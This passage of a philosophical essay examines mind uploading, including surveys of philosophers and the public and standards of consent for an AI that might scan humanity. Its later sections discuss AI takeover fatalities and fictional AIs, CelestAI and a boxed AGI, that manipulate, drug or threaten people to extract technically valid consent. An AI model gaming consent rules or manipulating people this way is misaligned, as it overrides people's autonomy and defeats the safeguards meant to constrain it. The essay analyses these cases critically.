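Much of this is evidence that duplicating a neuron would be difficult, but a superintelligent AI might manage it, simulating even the nitric oxide and the rest of the cell's chemistry. Seth would say that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. But he would then need a reason to think that metabolism matters to experience apart from its effects on what neurons do. The links he describes between feeling and survival could exist because conscious brains evolved to keep animals alive. If so, a machine might have the same feelings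 without the same needs.

Seth acknowledges that his arguments don't disprove functionalism. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth also allows that something not based on carbon might be alive in the relevant sense. An AI that took his view seriously could therefore try to build hardware that maintained itself, though nobody knows how closely it would have to resemble a cell.

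### Why the emulations' testimony doesn't help

Asking emulations whether they are conscious would not settle the question. A faithful emulation of Ana would say that it was conscious whichever theory of consciousness is correct, because it reproduces the processes that make Ana say so. The probability that it says so is close to 1 whether or not it is conscious, so by Bayes' theorem, hearing the report should not change our confidence. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that emulations are conscious should still think so after all eight billion emulations said they were.

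A denial of consciousness would be no more useful. If Ana's emulation said it felt nothing, the most likely explanation would be a faulty scan, because Ana wouldn't have said that. An emulation of Seth would remember arguing that programs probably aren't conscious, yet it would report that it could see the room. It might abandon the theory or distrust its reports. But Seth would presumably react the same way if someone falsely convinced him that he was an emulation.

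Chalmers's principle that rational, conscious beings are usually right about their experiences doesn't give us a reason to trust emulations' testimony that they are conscious. It applies only to conscious beings, so we would need to know that the emulations were conscious before we could use it.

### Evidence from living brains

Reports from people with partial implants would be better evidence, because a biological naturalist can agree that someone with a chip replacing 1 percent of her brain is still conscious. Chalmers notes that surgeons could in principle install his backup circuit and its switch in a volunteer, but he sees no point because the volunteer would certainly report that nothing had changed. Seth points out that experience can change without the person experiencing a change. Both sides therefore expect the same report if the circuit is an exact duplicate.

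We could learn more from imperfect implants. If engineers copied every signal they considered relevant and patients still said that colors looked dull, the engineers must have left out something that affects both experience and behavior. That would support Cao's doubts about replacing neurons. If patients instead noticed no change as the implants grew, it would be more plausible that functional duplicates are possible, and critics would have to suppose that people were failing to notice larger and larger losses.

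Research on how people misjudge their own experience also bears on the argument. For example, patients with Anton syndrome are blind but believe they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness would be so much harder to accept than theirs. A patient who was wrong about her sight but otherwise reasoned normally would considerably weaken the case against fading qualia.

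Researchers can also test the theories against each other, as they did with two of them in the adversarial collaboration that Seth has written about in Nautilus. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) accepts that our confidence in applying IIT to machines should depend on how well the theory has done in humans. If Φ explained better than rival theories why people lose consciousness in some conditions and not others, we would have more reason to worry about emulations on ordinary servers.

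Such tests have a limit, because a living brain has its organization, causal structure and metabolism all at once. According to IIT, for example, even neurons that aren't firing contribute to experience, so disabling some of them should change what a person experiences. But if those neurons weren't going to fire anyway, she would still say the same things at the time. There is a similar difficulty with the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal, reported by Seth, that anesthetics work by disrupting processes inside mitochondria. Even if Lane is right, the drugs may abolish experience by interfering with metabolism itself, or simply because the interference changes how neurons fire.

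Researchers would have to do this work before the AI scanned everyone. Afterwards, emulated scientists could repeat the experiments on emulated brains, but faithful emulations would give the same results as living brains. The scientists might then conclude that everyone in their world was conscious, even if nobody was.

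## What philosophers and the public believe about uploading

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about twice as many academic philosophers thought that uploading kills a person as thought that the person survives. The organizers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the online survey, about 80 percent of whom worked in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. One question described uploading as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation and offered two answers, survival and death. Of the roughly 1,000 people who answered, 27.5 percent accepted or leaned toward survival, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned toward death, and 18.4 percent gave some other answer.

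The organizers assigned the uploading question to a random sixth of respondents and made it optional for the rest, so enthusiasts could have distorted the result. Among everyone who saw the question, including those who skipped it or didn't know the topic, 25.0 percent chose survival and 49.4 percent chose death. Among those assigned the question, the figures were 24.7 and 51.7 percent. Adjusting for gender and specialization changed them by less than half a point. The difference was larger for a question about immortality, where 43.3 percent of everyone who saw it would choose to be immortal, compared with 36.7 percent of those assigned it. So the two-to-one ratio on uploading is probably accurate for this population, which leaves out philosophers who don't publish in English.

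Answers to a separate question about personal identity suggest that most of the pessimists are not animalists. On that question, 43.7 percent favored a psychological view, 19.1 percent a biological view, and 14.9 percent the view that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. People could choose more than one answer, and 26.6 percent gave other answers. Even if everyone who favored the biological view thought that uploading was death, they would make up only about a third of those who thought so. Still, 19.1 percent is nearly twice the one in ten implied by Olson's estimate, though some people who favored the biological view may think we are brains.

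Many philosophers who favor a psychological view of personal identity must also doubt that they would survive uploading. Even if everyone who chose survival held such a view, more than a third of the view's supporters did not choose survival. (This is approximate, because more people answered the question about identity.) The correlation between the two answers was 0.36, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of these philosophers may accept Parfit's Narrow criterion, which requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause. Others may doubt that the emulation would have a mental life.

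### Why more philosophers accept teletransportation

Philosophers were much more evenly divided on the same survey's question about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveler from new matter. Of those who responded, 35.2 percent chose survival, 40.1 percent chose death, and 24.8 percent gave other answers. People tended to answer the two questions the same way, with a correlation of 0.65. But the share choosing survival was about 8 points lower for uploading than for teletransportation, and the share choosing death was 14 points higher. This suggests some philosophers who can't decide about the teletransporter are fairly sure that uploading is fatal.

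Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain part of the difference. The man who steps out on Mars has a living human brain, so hardly anyone would deny that he is conscious. When the organizers asked which groups have at least some conscious members, 95.1 percent of respondents included adult humans, but only 39.2 percent included future AI systems. Another 26.8 percent denied that any future AI would be conscious, and about a third took neither position. Two-thirds also thought there is no understanding in Searle's Chinese room. Philosophers who expected conscious AI were more likely to think people survive uploading, with a correlation of 0.36.

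However, more philosophers accepted conscious AI than accepted survival, so some of them must think that a computer could be conscious without being the person whose brain it copied. Unlike uploading, the teletransporter also gives the traveler a human body. Someone who thinks that we are essentially human beings but don't need to keep our original matter could therefore accept the teletransporter and reject uploading.

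The wording may also have affected the answers. "Brain replaced by digital emulation" could describe a destructive scan or a slow replacement of neurons, and Weber would give different answers for the two. The question also didn't say that the emulation was conscious. Some respondents may have chosen death because they imagined a program with no experiences, and others because they imagined a conscious being who was somebody else. The 54.2 percent therefore can't be read as the share of philosophers who would agree with Olson that a perfectly good, conscious emulation of Ana still isn't Ana.

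Few philosophers seem to agree with Sider that such questions have no answer. In their survey of biostasis practitioners, McKenzie and colleagues discuss the teletransporter results and report that 7.5 percent of philosophers said there was no fact of the matter and 10.1 percent were agnostic or undecided.

Opinion about the teletransporter had changed little since the first PhilPapers Survey in 2009. In comparable departments, and counting people who skipped the question, support for survival went from 36.2 to 36.0 percent and support for death from 31.1 to 34.3 percent. Support for survival didn't grow even though support for psychological views of identity, which seem most favorable to it, rose from 33.6 to 37.0 percent. The organizers didn't ask about uploading in 2009. The answers about AI consciousness may be the most dated, because the later survey closed two years before the release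 of ChatGPT.

Some philosophers who expect to survive the scan might still object to living in a simulated world. When asked whether they would enter an experience machine, a hypothetical device that could give them whatever experiences they liked, 76.9 percent of the philosophers said no and 13.3 percent said yes. The comparison with uploading is loose, because Ana's friends and family would be in the simulated world with her.

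### Moral approval in the United States and Finland

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) measured whether ordinary people morally approve of uploading, not whether they believe a person survives it. Participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy the function of each to a computer. When the machines have finished, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated nine or ten statements, such as "What the scientist did should be illegal," on a seven-point scale.

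The results are hard to use as evidence about survival because participants read a story in which the scientist wakes up. Someone who thought uploading was fatal would have to disbelieve the story or decide that a different person had woken up. Such a person might still approve because the scientist risked only his own life, while someone certain that he survived might condemn him as reckless.

The four samples included 952 people in total. The first consisted of Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the next two of visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, and the last of Finnish students, most of them women. Sexual disgust, concern for purity and interest in science fiction predicted approval fairly consistently. The researchers measured sexual disgust by asking how disgusting people would find, for example, overhearing strangers having sex, and concern for purity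 with statements about decency and chastity.

The table shows how many points approval changed on the seven-point scale for each one-point increase in a characteristic, with the other characteristics in the model held constant. The American sample was scored on disapproval, so its signs are reversed.

| Sample | People | Interest in science fiction | Concern for purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
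| American online workers | 268 | +0.10 | −0.25 | not in the model |
| Finnish library visitors, first study | 160 | +0.24 | −0.27 | not in the model |
| Finnish library visitors, second study | 221 | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Finnish students | 303 | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In the second library study, people with the highest possible interest in science fiction were predicted to approve of uploading by about 1.7 points more than people with the lowest. Among the Americans, the predicted difference was only 0.6 points. Laakasuo and colleagues think that films and books make people more comfortable with uploading. This is plausible, but people who already like the idea may also seek out stories about it, and we can't tell from these studies which explanation is right. In the library studies, men and women approved to different degrees, but not once the researchers accounted for interest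 in science fiction.

Despite the link with disgust, most participants didn't say they found uploading revolting. When Laakasuo and colleagues asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average answer was below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Sensitivity to germs didn't predict disapproval. The needle might have put people off, so in the second library study the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them. The results were similar.

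The researchers also randomly varied details of the story. In the first library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, his heart either stopped or kept beating after his brain activity had ceased. Neither variation made a detectable difference to approval. The result for the heart would be surprising if people judged uploading as animalists do, but the studies could easily have missed a modest effect because each group had only about 40 to 55 people.

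Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people probably see uploading as a way to extend life rather than as dying. They base this partly on their finding that people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more. The coefficient for death anxiety was 0.15, but it fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant once sexual disgust was added to the model. They also report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. But they describe higher scores on their suicide scale as meaning greater approval of suicide, and higher scores went with greater approval of uploading, so either the description or the interpretation must be wrong. If the description is right, people who accepted uploading were also more accepting of suicide, which doesn't help to show that they saw uploading as survival.

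### Manipulative people

Some writers on AI risk have worried that uploading might appeal most to callous people who would use it to gain power over others. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *The dark path to eternal life*. They gave much the same story to 1,007 native English speakers recruited online, who also filled in a questionnaire about antisocial traits and judged twelve dilemmas about harming one person to save several or to prevent suffering.

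Before collecting the data, the researchers published their hypotheses, including that people with psychopathic tendencies would approve more of uploading. The results did not support this prediction. Approval was instead higher among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way." Utilitarian attitudes explained part of this link, because Machiavellian people were more willing to accept harming one person to benefit others, and people who accepted this approved more of uploading.

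The paper concludes that the results support the worry about who would adopt the technology. This goes further than the evidence, because someone can approve of a scientist in a story without wanting to upload, and can want to upload without planning to dominate everyone else. The worry also applies only to voluntary uploading. If an AI scanned all eight billion people, manipulative people would be no more common among the emulations than they had been among the living.

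### Religion, the afterlife and a life that matters

Religious people approve less of uploading in some samples. In the American sample of 2018, each additional point of religiosity predicted 0.11 more points of disapproval, even after Laakasuo and colleagues controlled for purity and science fiction. In the first Finnish library study, religious people also approved less, but the effect disappeared when the model included other moral attitudes. Finland is much more secular than the United States, so religiosity may mean something different there. Among philosophers, specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy were more likely than their colleagues to believe in God and less likely to think that people survive uploading, although the correlation with belief in survival was only −0.16.

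*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) looks at beliefs about the afterlife in particular. It uses the same 1,007 people as the 2021 study, so it isn't independent evidence about the public, and the researchers had not registered these analyses in advance. They divided the participants into three groups:

| Belief about what follows death | People | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
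| The conscious personality ends | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| The conscious personality continues in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant but modest. The whole sample averaged about 4.2, close to the midpoint of 4, and even the believers were nearly neutral. The sample was unusual, since about a third of those recruited were atheists and another third were agnostics.

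The first group's approval is odd if we take their answers literally. They had chosen the statement that the conscious personality "ceases permanently when the body dies." The scientist's body collapses at the end of the procedure, so by their own account he should be gone. Perhaps they were thinking only of ordinary deaths, in which nobody copies the brain, or perhaps they approved without deciding whether the scientist had survived. Either way, people's views of the afterlife seem a poor guide to what they think happens to an uploaded person.

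The study also measured how strongly people felt that their lives matter, using statements such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters." The more strongly people agreed, the less they approved of uploading. The correlation was −0.19, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in approval. It appeared in all three groups and was strongest among people who were uncertain about an afterlife. People who felt that their lives had purpose or made sense also approved slightly less, but these links disappeared once the researchers controlled for the feeling of mattering.

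One explanation in the paper is that uploading offers a substitute for other kinds of immortality, so people who expect neither an afterlife nor a lasting legacy have more reason to want it. Another possibility is that people who think their lives matter are more alarmed by a procedure that might end them. Asking directly whether the scientist survived would help to decide between these explanations, since the first relies on the promise of survival and the second on doubt about it.

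### People who hope for revival

Biostasis practitioners are much more optimistic than philosophers. McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 respondents whether an emulation of a preserved person would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience. Sixteen (73 percent) favored yes, of whom 13 mostly or fully expected it and three leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not be, one leaned toward no, and one was unsure.

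The contrast with the 27.5 percent of philosophers is unsurprising given who took part. The researchers invited 46 people, mostly conference speakers and their own professional contacts, and they warn that people who choose this field are likely to be optimistic about it. The question was also more favorable to emulation, because respondents were to imagine a complete emulation done as well as possible, on brain-like hardware if necessary. Those who would never want biostasis themselves were to answer as they imagined someone who had signed up for it would, so some of the 22 answers may be guesses about other people's opinions.

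Even people with a personal stake in revival disagree. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of cryonicists, who hope that doctors will one day revive their frozen bodies or brains. About half of them felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Some people who expect emulation to work still don't want it, partly because whoever controls the computer could mistreat the emulation. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this is more alarming if the emulation really is you.

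One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a skeptic would be unhappy to learn what it was running on, unless the skeptic had already come to terms with the possibility. So if the AI scanned all the philosophers and immediately repeated the PhilPapers Survey, about twice as many emulations would answer that uploading is death as would answer that it is survival.

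### Uploading other people

None of these studies asked whether it would be acceptable to upload someone without their consent, let alone everyone. The philosophers said only whether a person would survive. The practitioners considered revival as an option for themselves or for somebody who had signed up. The public judged a scientist who experimented on himself, and their approval may have depended on that. A participant could consistently believe that the scientist had every right to upload himself but should go to prison if he released the machines into the city's water supply.

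An experiment could separate these judgments by changing who gets uploaded. Each participant would read about a scientist who uploads either himself, a willing volunteer, or a sleeping neighbor. Participants would then say whether the person who wakes up is conscious, whether it is the same person as before, and whether the scientist acted wrongly. If people condemned the neighbor's upload just as strongly when they believed that the neighbor had survived, they would mainly be objecting to the lack of consent. If they condemned it much less, the main objection would be to what people saw as a killing.

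A further version could replace the scientist with an AI and the neighbor with all of humanity. People might answer this version differently, because no biological people would be left to take care of the emulations or switch them off if something had gone wrong, as there would be if only one person were uploaded. Someone who thought there was a small chance that emulations feel nothing might let a few volunteers take the risk but still refuse to let the AI take it for the whole species.

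## Consent, and uploading people who object

If nobody can prove whether Ana would survive the scan, the AI could let her decide whether to risk it. People already make such decisions about dangerous operations, and a rule against uploading anyone who hasn't agreed doesn't seem to need a theory of identity. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt makes people's approval part of his definition of death. He counts a non-consensual upload as a death if the person wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, even if their objection is to life after the upload. He doesn't count uploads that people agree to or would accept on reflection.

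The definition of death also covers people whom an AI alters without their informed consent, if they would consider the change about as bad as death or if it leaves them extremely different. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He agreed with a commenter that people also count as dead if the AI pauses their emulations and never restarts them. He counts it as extinction if an AI takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. Uploading all eight billion people would therefore be extinction if they would never accept it, but not if they volunteered.

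Suppose Ruth approves of being uploaded, Joan objects, and neither would change her mind however long she thought about it. The machine does the same thing to both, but Greenblatt would count only Joan as dead. This is a reasonable way to estimate how bad a takeover would be, because people's considered objections are a fair guide to what harms them. But Greenblatt doesn't claim that Ruth's approval keeps her alive, so she can't use his definition to work out whether she will wake up.

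### A poor life or a rich simulation

The commenter who questioned Greenblatt's cost estimates also questioned his use of consent. Suppose an AI maneuvers people into a situation where they can die, live as biological humans at some modest standard, or live perhaps a thousand times better as emulations. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but called this ambiguous consent at best. He thought most people would consider the result closer to death than to survival unless they were fully informed, and he wondered whether an online poll might change his mind or Greenblatt's. A poll would mainly measure present beliefs, and Greenblatt's definition doesn't depend on those.

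The case shows that approval can mean little when someone else has chosen the options. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger would endorse that decision on reflection, since the alternative was being shot, but he wouldn't endorse the mugging. Likewise, Ana might be right to choose the simulation over a bleak shelter and still object that the AI could have offered her something better than the shelter.

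Greenblatt replied that uploads people would later accept are messy to classify, especially if the AI goes ahead because it knows they will accept. He was tempted not to call them deaths, though he had earlier been happy to count every non-consensual upload as one. He didn't think the choice would change his estimates much. He also thought it would be natural for an AI that cares slightly about people not to upload those who consider it death, unless there were no better options. The commenter thought this was too specific a kind of caring to expect, because beings far more intelligent than we are might respect our agency the way we respect that of trees.

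Nate Soares commented on a related scenario in which an AI sells backups of people to aliens, and he expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. He also thought that the ordinary concept of death becomes unreliable if the aliens buy several copies of someone, wait billions of years to run them, or distort them first. Even if people would be wrong to call the step death, their view of it matters to consent, because someone who agrees to be "preserved" has not agreed to a procedure she would call killing.

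Another commenter pointed out that many religious people would prefer death to being uploaded and kept in an alien zoo, because they hope their souls will continue. If such a person is uploaded against her will, counting her as dead may understate her objection.

### Three standards of approval

Under a standard of actual consent, Ana must agree before the scan, knowing what it involves. She needn't know whether she will survive. Patients agree to experimental operations without knowing whether they will work, and Ana could agree after hearing that philosophers disagree about survival and that no one can tell from the emulations' reports whether they are conscious. If the AI instead told her as a fact that she would wake up in a simulated world, her consent would be valid only if that was true, because otherwise she wouldn't have agreed to what was actually done to her.

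If Ruth consented to being uploaded and understood the risk, the AI has not wronged her, but she may still have died and lost fifty years of life.

To avoid wronging people, an AI can respect a refusal to be uploaded without first working out who is right about identity. A competent adult who is a Jehovah's Witness can generally refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and doctors who gave it to her anyway would wrong her even if her beliefs about blood are false. Joan might be mistaken that the scan is fatal, but the AI would still wrong her by scanning her against her will.

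Asking everyone could be impossible in an emergency. If the AI discovered that an asteroid would destroy the Earth in an hour, it might have to presume that people would agree to be scanned, as doctors do when they operate on unconscious patients. Greenblatt's exception for cases with no better options would go further and allow the AI to scan Joan, who has already refused. Doctors can't override the Jehovah's Witness's refusal in this way, even when a transfusion is her only chance.

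Endorsement on reflection is a weaker standard, because the AI could scan Joan despite her refusal if it expected her to approve after being given the facts and reflecting on them. If those facts include whether she would survive, the AI has to know the answer before it can predict her approval, so it can't use her approval to avoid the question. If they don't, or if there is no such fact, her conclusion may depend on which arguments she hears and in what order, as Freddie's does.

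The AI would also need to find out what Joan would conclude after, say, a month of study. The most accurate method might be to emulate her for a month and ask the emulation. But the AI would then have uploaded Joan without her consent to find out whether uploading her was allowed. A cruder prediction would avoid this, but would be less reliable for people whose opinions are hard to predict.

Even an accurate prediction that someone will be glad to have been uploaded might not justify scanning them over their objection. Suppose a woman's relatives burn down her house so that she will move closer to them, and she becomes happier there and comes to prefer it. They may have been right about what would be good for her, but she can be glad she moved and still say they had no right to burn down her house.

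The weakest standard of consent is to ask the emulation afterwards whether it approves. This is circular, because the emulation's approval counts as Ana's only if the emulation is Ana. If it is someone else, the procedure killed Ana and created it, so it has an obvious interest in approving.

Even if the emulation were Ana, its answer would not be very informative. One practitioner in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues expected a faithful emulation to share its original's opinion of uploading, writing that "identity is as identity does." So if the AI asks on the first morning, it learns what people thought before the scan, which it could have learned by asking them then. Later answers could be different, because Joan's emulation might find that it likes the simulated world. But the AI controls that world and the emulation's code, so if it needed only later approval, it could scan everyone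 who objected and then make their emulations grateful.

*A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* shows what can happen when an AI combines these standards. A man called B refuses a destructive scan, so the AI scans him without harming him and returns a week later, when his emulation is enjoying itself in a simulation. The AI proposes to kill B and use his atoms to improve the simulation. It points out that B signed up for uploading, that his emulation wants this, and that the resources B would use in one human lifespan could give the emulation eons of happiness, but B protests that he wants to live.

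The AI cannot touch B without his permission, so it looks for ways to get it. When he orders it to stop persuading him, it obeys, but then predicts that another AI inside the simulation will torture copies of him unless he agrees. The author argues that B's preferences are inconsistent over time and between him and his emulation, which lets the AI use his past self and his emulation to outvote him. Rather than making everyone's preferences consistent, it would be simpler to let only the living person consent to their own death, and to let them withdraw consent at any time. This would rule out the AI's first two arguments in the dialogue, but it wouldn't stop the threat, which is meant to make B himself consent.

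### Death and consent in current law

Under current law, a destructive scan would kill the person whether or not the emulation worked. In the United States, the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, which most states have adopted in some form, treats someone as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. British doctors and courts use a similar test that focuses on the brain stem. The American act refers to the functions of the brain, and the AI has cut Ana's brain into slices. This counts against the argument, which a lawyer for the AI might make, that those functions had not stopped because a computer was now performing them.

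Gradual replacement is harder to classify. After Dave's last neuron is replaced, his heart is still beating and he can hold a conversation, but one could argue that all functions of his brain have ceased. No court would want to declare him dead. Legislators wrote the legal definitions of death to help doctors decide when to stop treatment or remove organs, so they are poor evidence about what happens to a person in a scanner.

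The law already limits when people who hope for revival can be preserved. McKenzie and colleagues note that under the best conditions available, preservation begins just after legal death is declared, usually within ten minutes of cardiac arrest. Starting earlier would preserve the brain better, and people sometimes do this for their pets, but doing it to a human would mean ending a life the law still protects.

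Consent generally doesn't excuse killing. A victim's agreement is no defense to murder in England or the United States. In Germany, killing someone at their earnest request is a lesser crime, but it carries up to five years in prison. The Netherlands and Canada allow doctors to end a patient's life on request, under conditions such as unbearable suffering or a grievous and incurable illness. A healthy thirty-year-old who was just curious about the simulated world wouldn't qualify, so anyone who scanned her could be guilty of homicide.

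A legislature could declare that an emulation is legally the person it came from. A voluntary scan would then resemble surgery, and a forced one would resemble operating on a patient who had refused. The legal status of a voluntary scan therefore depends on whether scanning legally counts as killing, but a forced scan is a serious crime either way. After the AI had scanned everyone, however, all the judges would be emulations. If they ruled that the scan had killed everyone, they would also be ruling that none of them was the person the government had appointed.

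### When consent becomes the target

Requiring the AI to obtain people's consent would be enough if its goal didn't depend on their answers. But an AI that can reach its goal only by uploading people has a reason to get them to agree. The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story published online in 2012 under the pseudonym Iceman, is in this position.

In *Friendship is Optimal*, as TV Tropes summarizes it, a games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. CelestAI's only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns how to upload players permanently, which destroys their bodies and turns them into ponies. Its programming forbids it to coerce anyone directly and requires it to get people's agreement before uploading them. But it only has to follow the wording of these restrictions, so people can agree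 by saying the right words, even if they don't understand what they are agreeing to.

CelestAI therefore studies what will make each person say them. It tries to persuade David, a lonely young man, by telling him why women aren't interested in him. Lars, an executive who cares about money and status, gets drunk on one virtual beer, apparently because the AI has injected alcohol into his blood. After a miserable month as a pony, Lars asks why CelestAI didn't lead him to want his mind changed so that he would enjoy himself, and then realizes that it has just done so.

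A recorded "yes" is a proxy, in the sense of Goodhart's law, for free and informed agreement. The two usually go together because the people who ask for our consent are about as clever as we are and have limited time to persuade us. CelestAI has neither limitation. It can also keep asking after every refusal, while a single acceptance is final. Suppose that each conversation has an independent 1 percent chance of persuading Joan. After 500 conversations, the chance that she has said yes at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. At one conversation a day, that takes less than a year and a half.

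Stricter rules would help, such as making the AI wait a year after each refusal, or requiring Joan to agree on several occasions, sober and after talking to critics of uploading. But an optimizer would treat each new rule as another condition to satisfy. In *The Elysium Proposal*, an AI must not create any mind that doesn't enthusiastically consent to being created, so it tries to build one that will consent. The post argues that even if people closed this loophole, a sufficiently clever AI would find strategies that no human could comprehend. Removing the AI's stake in the person's answer seems more promising, much as patients have less to fear from a surgeon on a salary than from one paid a bonus per operation. But an AI whose goal is to minimize deaths would always have a stake in the answer if it believed that uploading saved lives.

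Real AI systems may not work like CelestAI. According to *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), image generators contain nothing that makes plans and picks the one with the highest score, and GPT-4 gave fairly good answers when asked what people want. These observations count against the story as a forecast of how developers would build AI, but they do less to show that consent would be safe. CelestAI also understands human morality very well, and it uses this knowledge to find out what will persuade people. Developers who reward a system whenever users agree to something give it some of the same incentive to persuade, even if nobody has written a utility function.

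Readers disagree about whether the story ends badly. One person who replied to the dialogue about B would choose the story's world over ours because so much of what people value survives in it. The dialogue's author finds it dystopian, but concedes that people who regard an emulation as another self will tend to think the story ends well, even though they dislike how the AI got there. That seems right, so someone can approve of the outcome and still think CelestAI treated Lars appallingly.

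### Deciding for everyone

Suppose the AI holds a referendum and 99 percent of people vote to upload everyone. The other 1 percent are still 80 million people, and outvoting Joan answers her objection no better than overruling her would. We need majority decisions when people must all do the same thing, such as drive on one side of the road, but the AI can upload Ruth and leave Joan alone. For the same reason, a majority who thought uploading was suicide would need a very good argument to forbid it to a dying patient who considered it her last chance.

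Even when individuals choose for themselves, their decisions can still depend on what others do. In a town of 100 people, one person might upload regardless of what the others do, a second once one person has left, a third once two have left, and so on. Everybody would upload, although 99 of them would have stayed if nobody else had gone. Each person would have consented given how many had already left, but nearly all of them would have voted against the final outcome.

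CelestAI benefits from a process of this kind, which the dialogue calls a "race to the bottom". People with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for the simulation, which makes life outside worse, so more people leave. Lars complains that his fortune is becoming worthless because hardly anyone is left to spend it on. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of fans' notes on the story, mentions that the AI lets a man who won't upload die rather than give him medical aid. A vote would be more useful for deciding how fast uploading should go, and which hospitals and farms the AI must keep running for those who stay, than for deciding who gets scanned.

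Children can't consent in the way adults can, and about two billion people are under 15. Parents may agree to surgery that benefits their child but not to the child's death, so whether they can authorize a scan depends on the disputed question of whether the child would survive it. Asking what a baby would endorse on reflection is little help, because there may be no single opinion that the child would reach. A girl who grows up among emulations will probably approve of having been uploaded, but the same girl raised on a farm might be horrified. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a girl named Rachel runs away from an abusive mother to one of the AI's centers and becomes a pony. She wants to get away, but that doesn't show she understands the scan, and a foster family would also have rescued her.

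For most children, the AI could wait. At the hypothetical accident rate of one in a million per year, an eight-year-old would have about a one in 100,000 chance of dying before she turned 18. Scanning her now would be safer only if the scan had a lower chance than that of killing her, and nobody who has followed the dispute about identity could be so confident. Waiting would not help a child dying of something the AI can't cure, or a man in an irreversible coma. For the man, the AI could follow what he said while he was well, as doctors do with advance directives. The dying child's parents would have to decide under the same uncertainty as everyone else, but she would lose much less than a healthy child if the scan killed her.

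Joan's refusal protects her only if her life after refusing is acceptable. Offering her a wonderful simulated life isn't coercive just because it is much better than what she has, any more than a very good job offer would be. The offer becomes a threat if the AI makes her present life worse, or withholds help it would otherwise have given, to get her to accept. Some essays about the future assume that life without uploading will be decent. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, summarizes one in which people may leave the planet with machines merged into their bodies, upload themselves, or stay on Earth as they are, with AI systems watching over all of them.

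Ruth's friends don't owe it to Joan to keep their bodies so that her town will still have a baker. People leave declining villages all the time, and those who remain usually can't stop them. The AI has less of an excuse for leaving Joan without services, because on Greenblatt's figures it could supply bread, medicine and roads to everyone who stayed for a tiny fraction of its resources. But it couldn't give her back her old neighbors, and if nearly everyone else uploaded, she might eventually agree to it out of loneliness, even if the AI had treated her fairly throughout.

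## Keeping biological humans as a hedge

The AI and everyone who agreed to the scan could be wrong about whether people survive it. One precaution would be to upload some people and leave the rest biological, in case uploading turns out to be death. Before considering what that would do for humanity, it helps to consider one person deciding for herself, because there is a well-known argument that she should refuse.

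### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uploading is irrational even for someone who thinks it would probably work. He presents the decision as a bet on whether Ray Kurzweil or John Searle is right. Kurzweil, a futurist, expects that computers will think and that people will keep their minds when they upload, while Searle denies that running a program could ever produce thought.

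| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with any enhancements that leave your brain intact | You live, with the same enhancements |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live, free of disease and vastly more intelligent | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

Agar calls this Searle's wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even doubters should try to believe in God because the reward for being right is infinite. Anything else that would make uploading fatal, such as animalism being true, could replace Searle's view in the table. Agar also applies the wager to gradual replacement. He would let surgeons replace the parts of a brain that process vision, for instance, but would stop well before most of the person's thinking ran on electronics.

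No outcome in the table is infinitely good or bad, so the probabilities matter. Agar says that someone who is 80 percent confident in Kurzweil's view should still refuse. Suppose refusing is worth 1, death 0 and a successful upload *u*, and let *p* be the chance that uploading is fatal. Uploading has the higher expected value if (1 − *p*)*u* is greater than 1, which means *u* must exceed 1.25 when *p* is 0.2. So by this calculation, Agar's claim holds only if life as an emulation would be at most 25 percent better than the life the person would otherwise have.

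Agar has two reasons for thinking the gain from uploading would be small. First, staying biological would also be very good. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey uses "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which new therapies add years to people's lives faster than the years go by. Agar expects medicine to reach this point before anyone can upload, because uploading also needs a complete neuroscience. Second, we have few desires that only an enormous intellect could satisfy. Most of us would prefer a one in ten chance of a million dollars to a one in a thousand chance of a hundred million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of the things we want. Agar adds that a being so much more intelligent might no longer care about her children, which most parents would find chilling.

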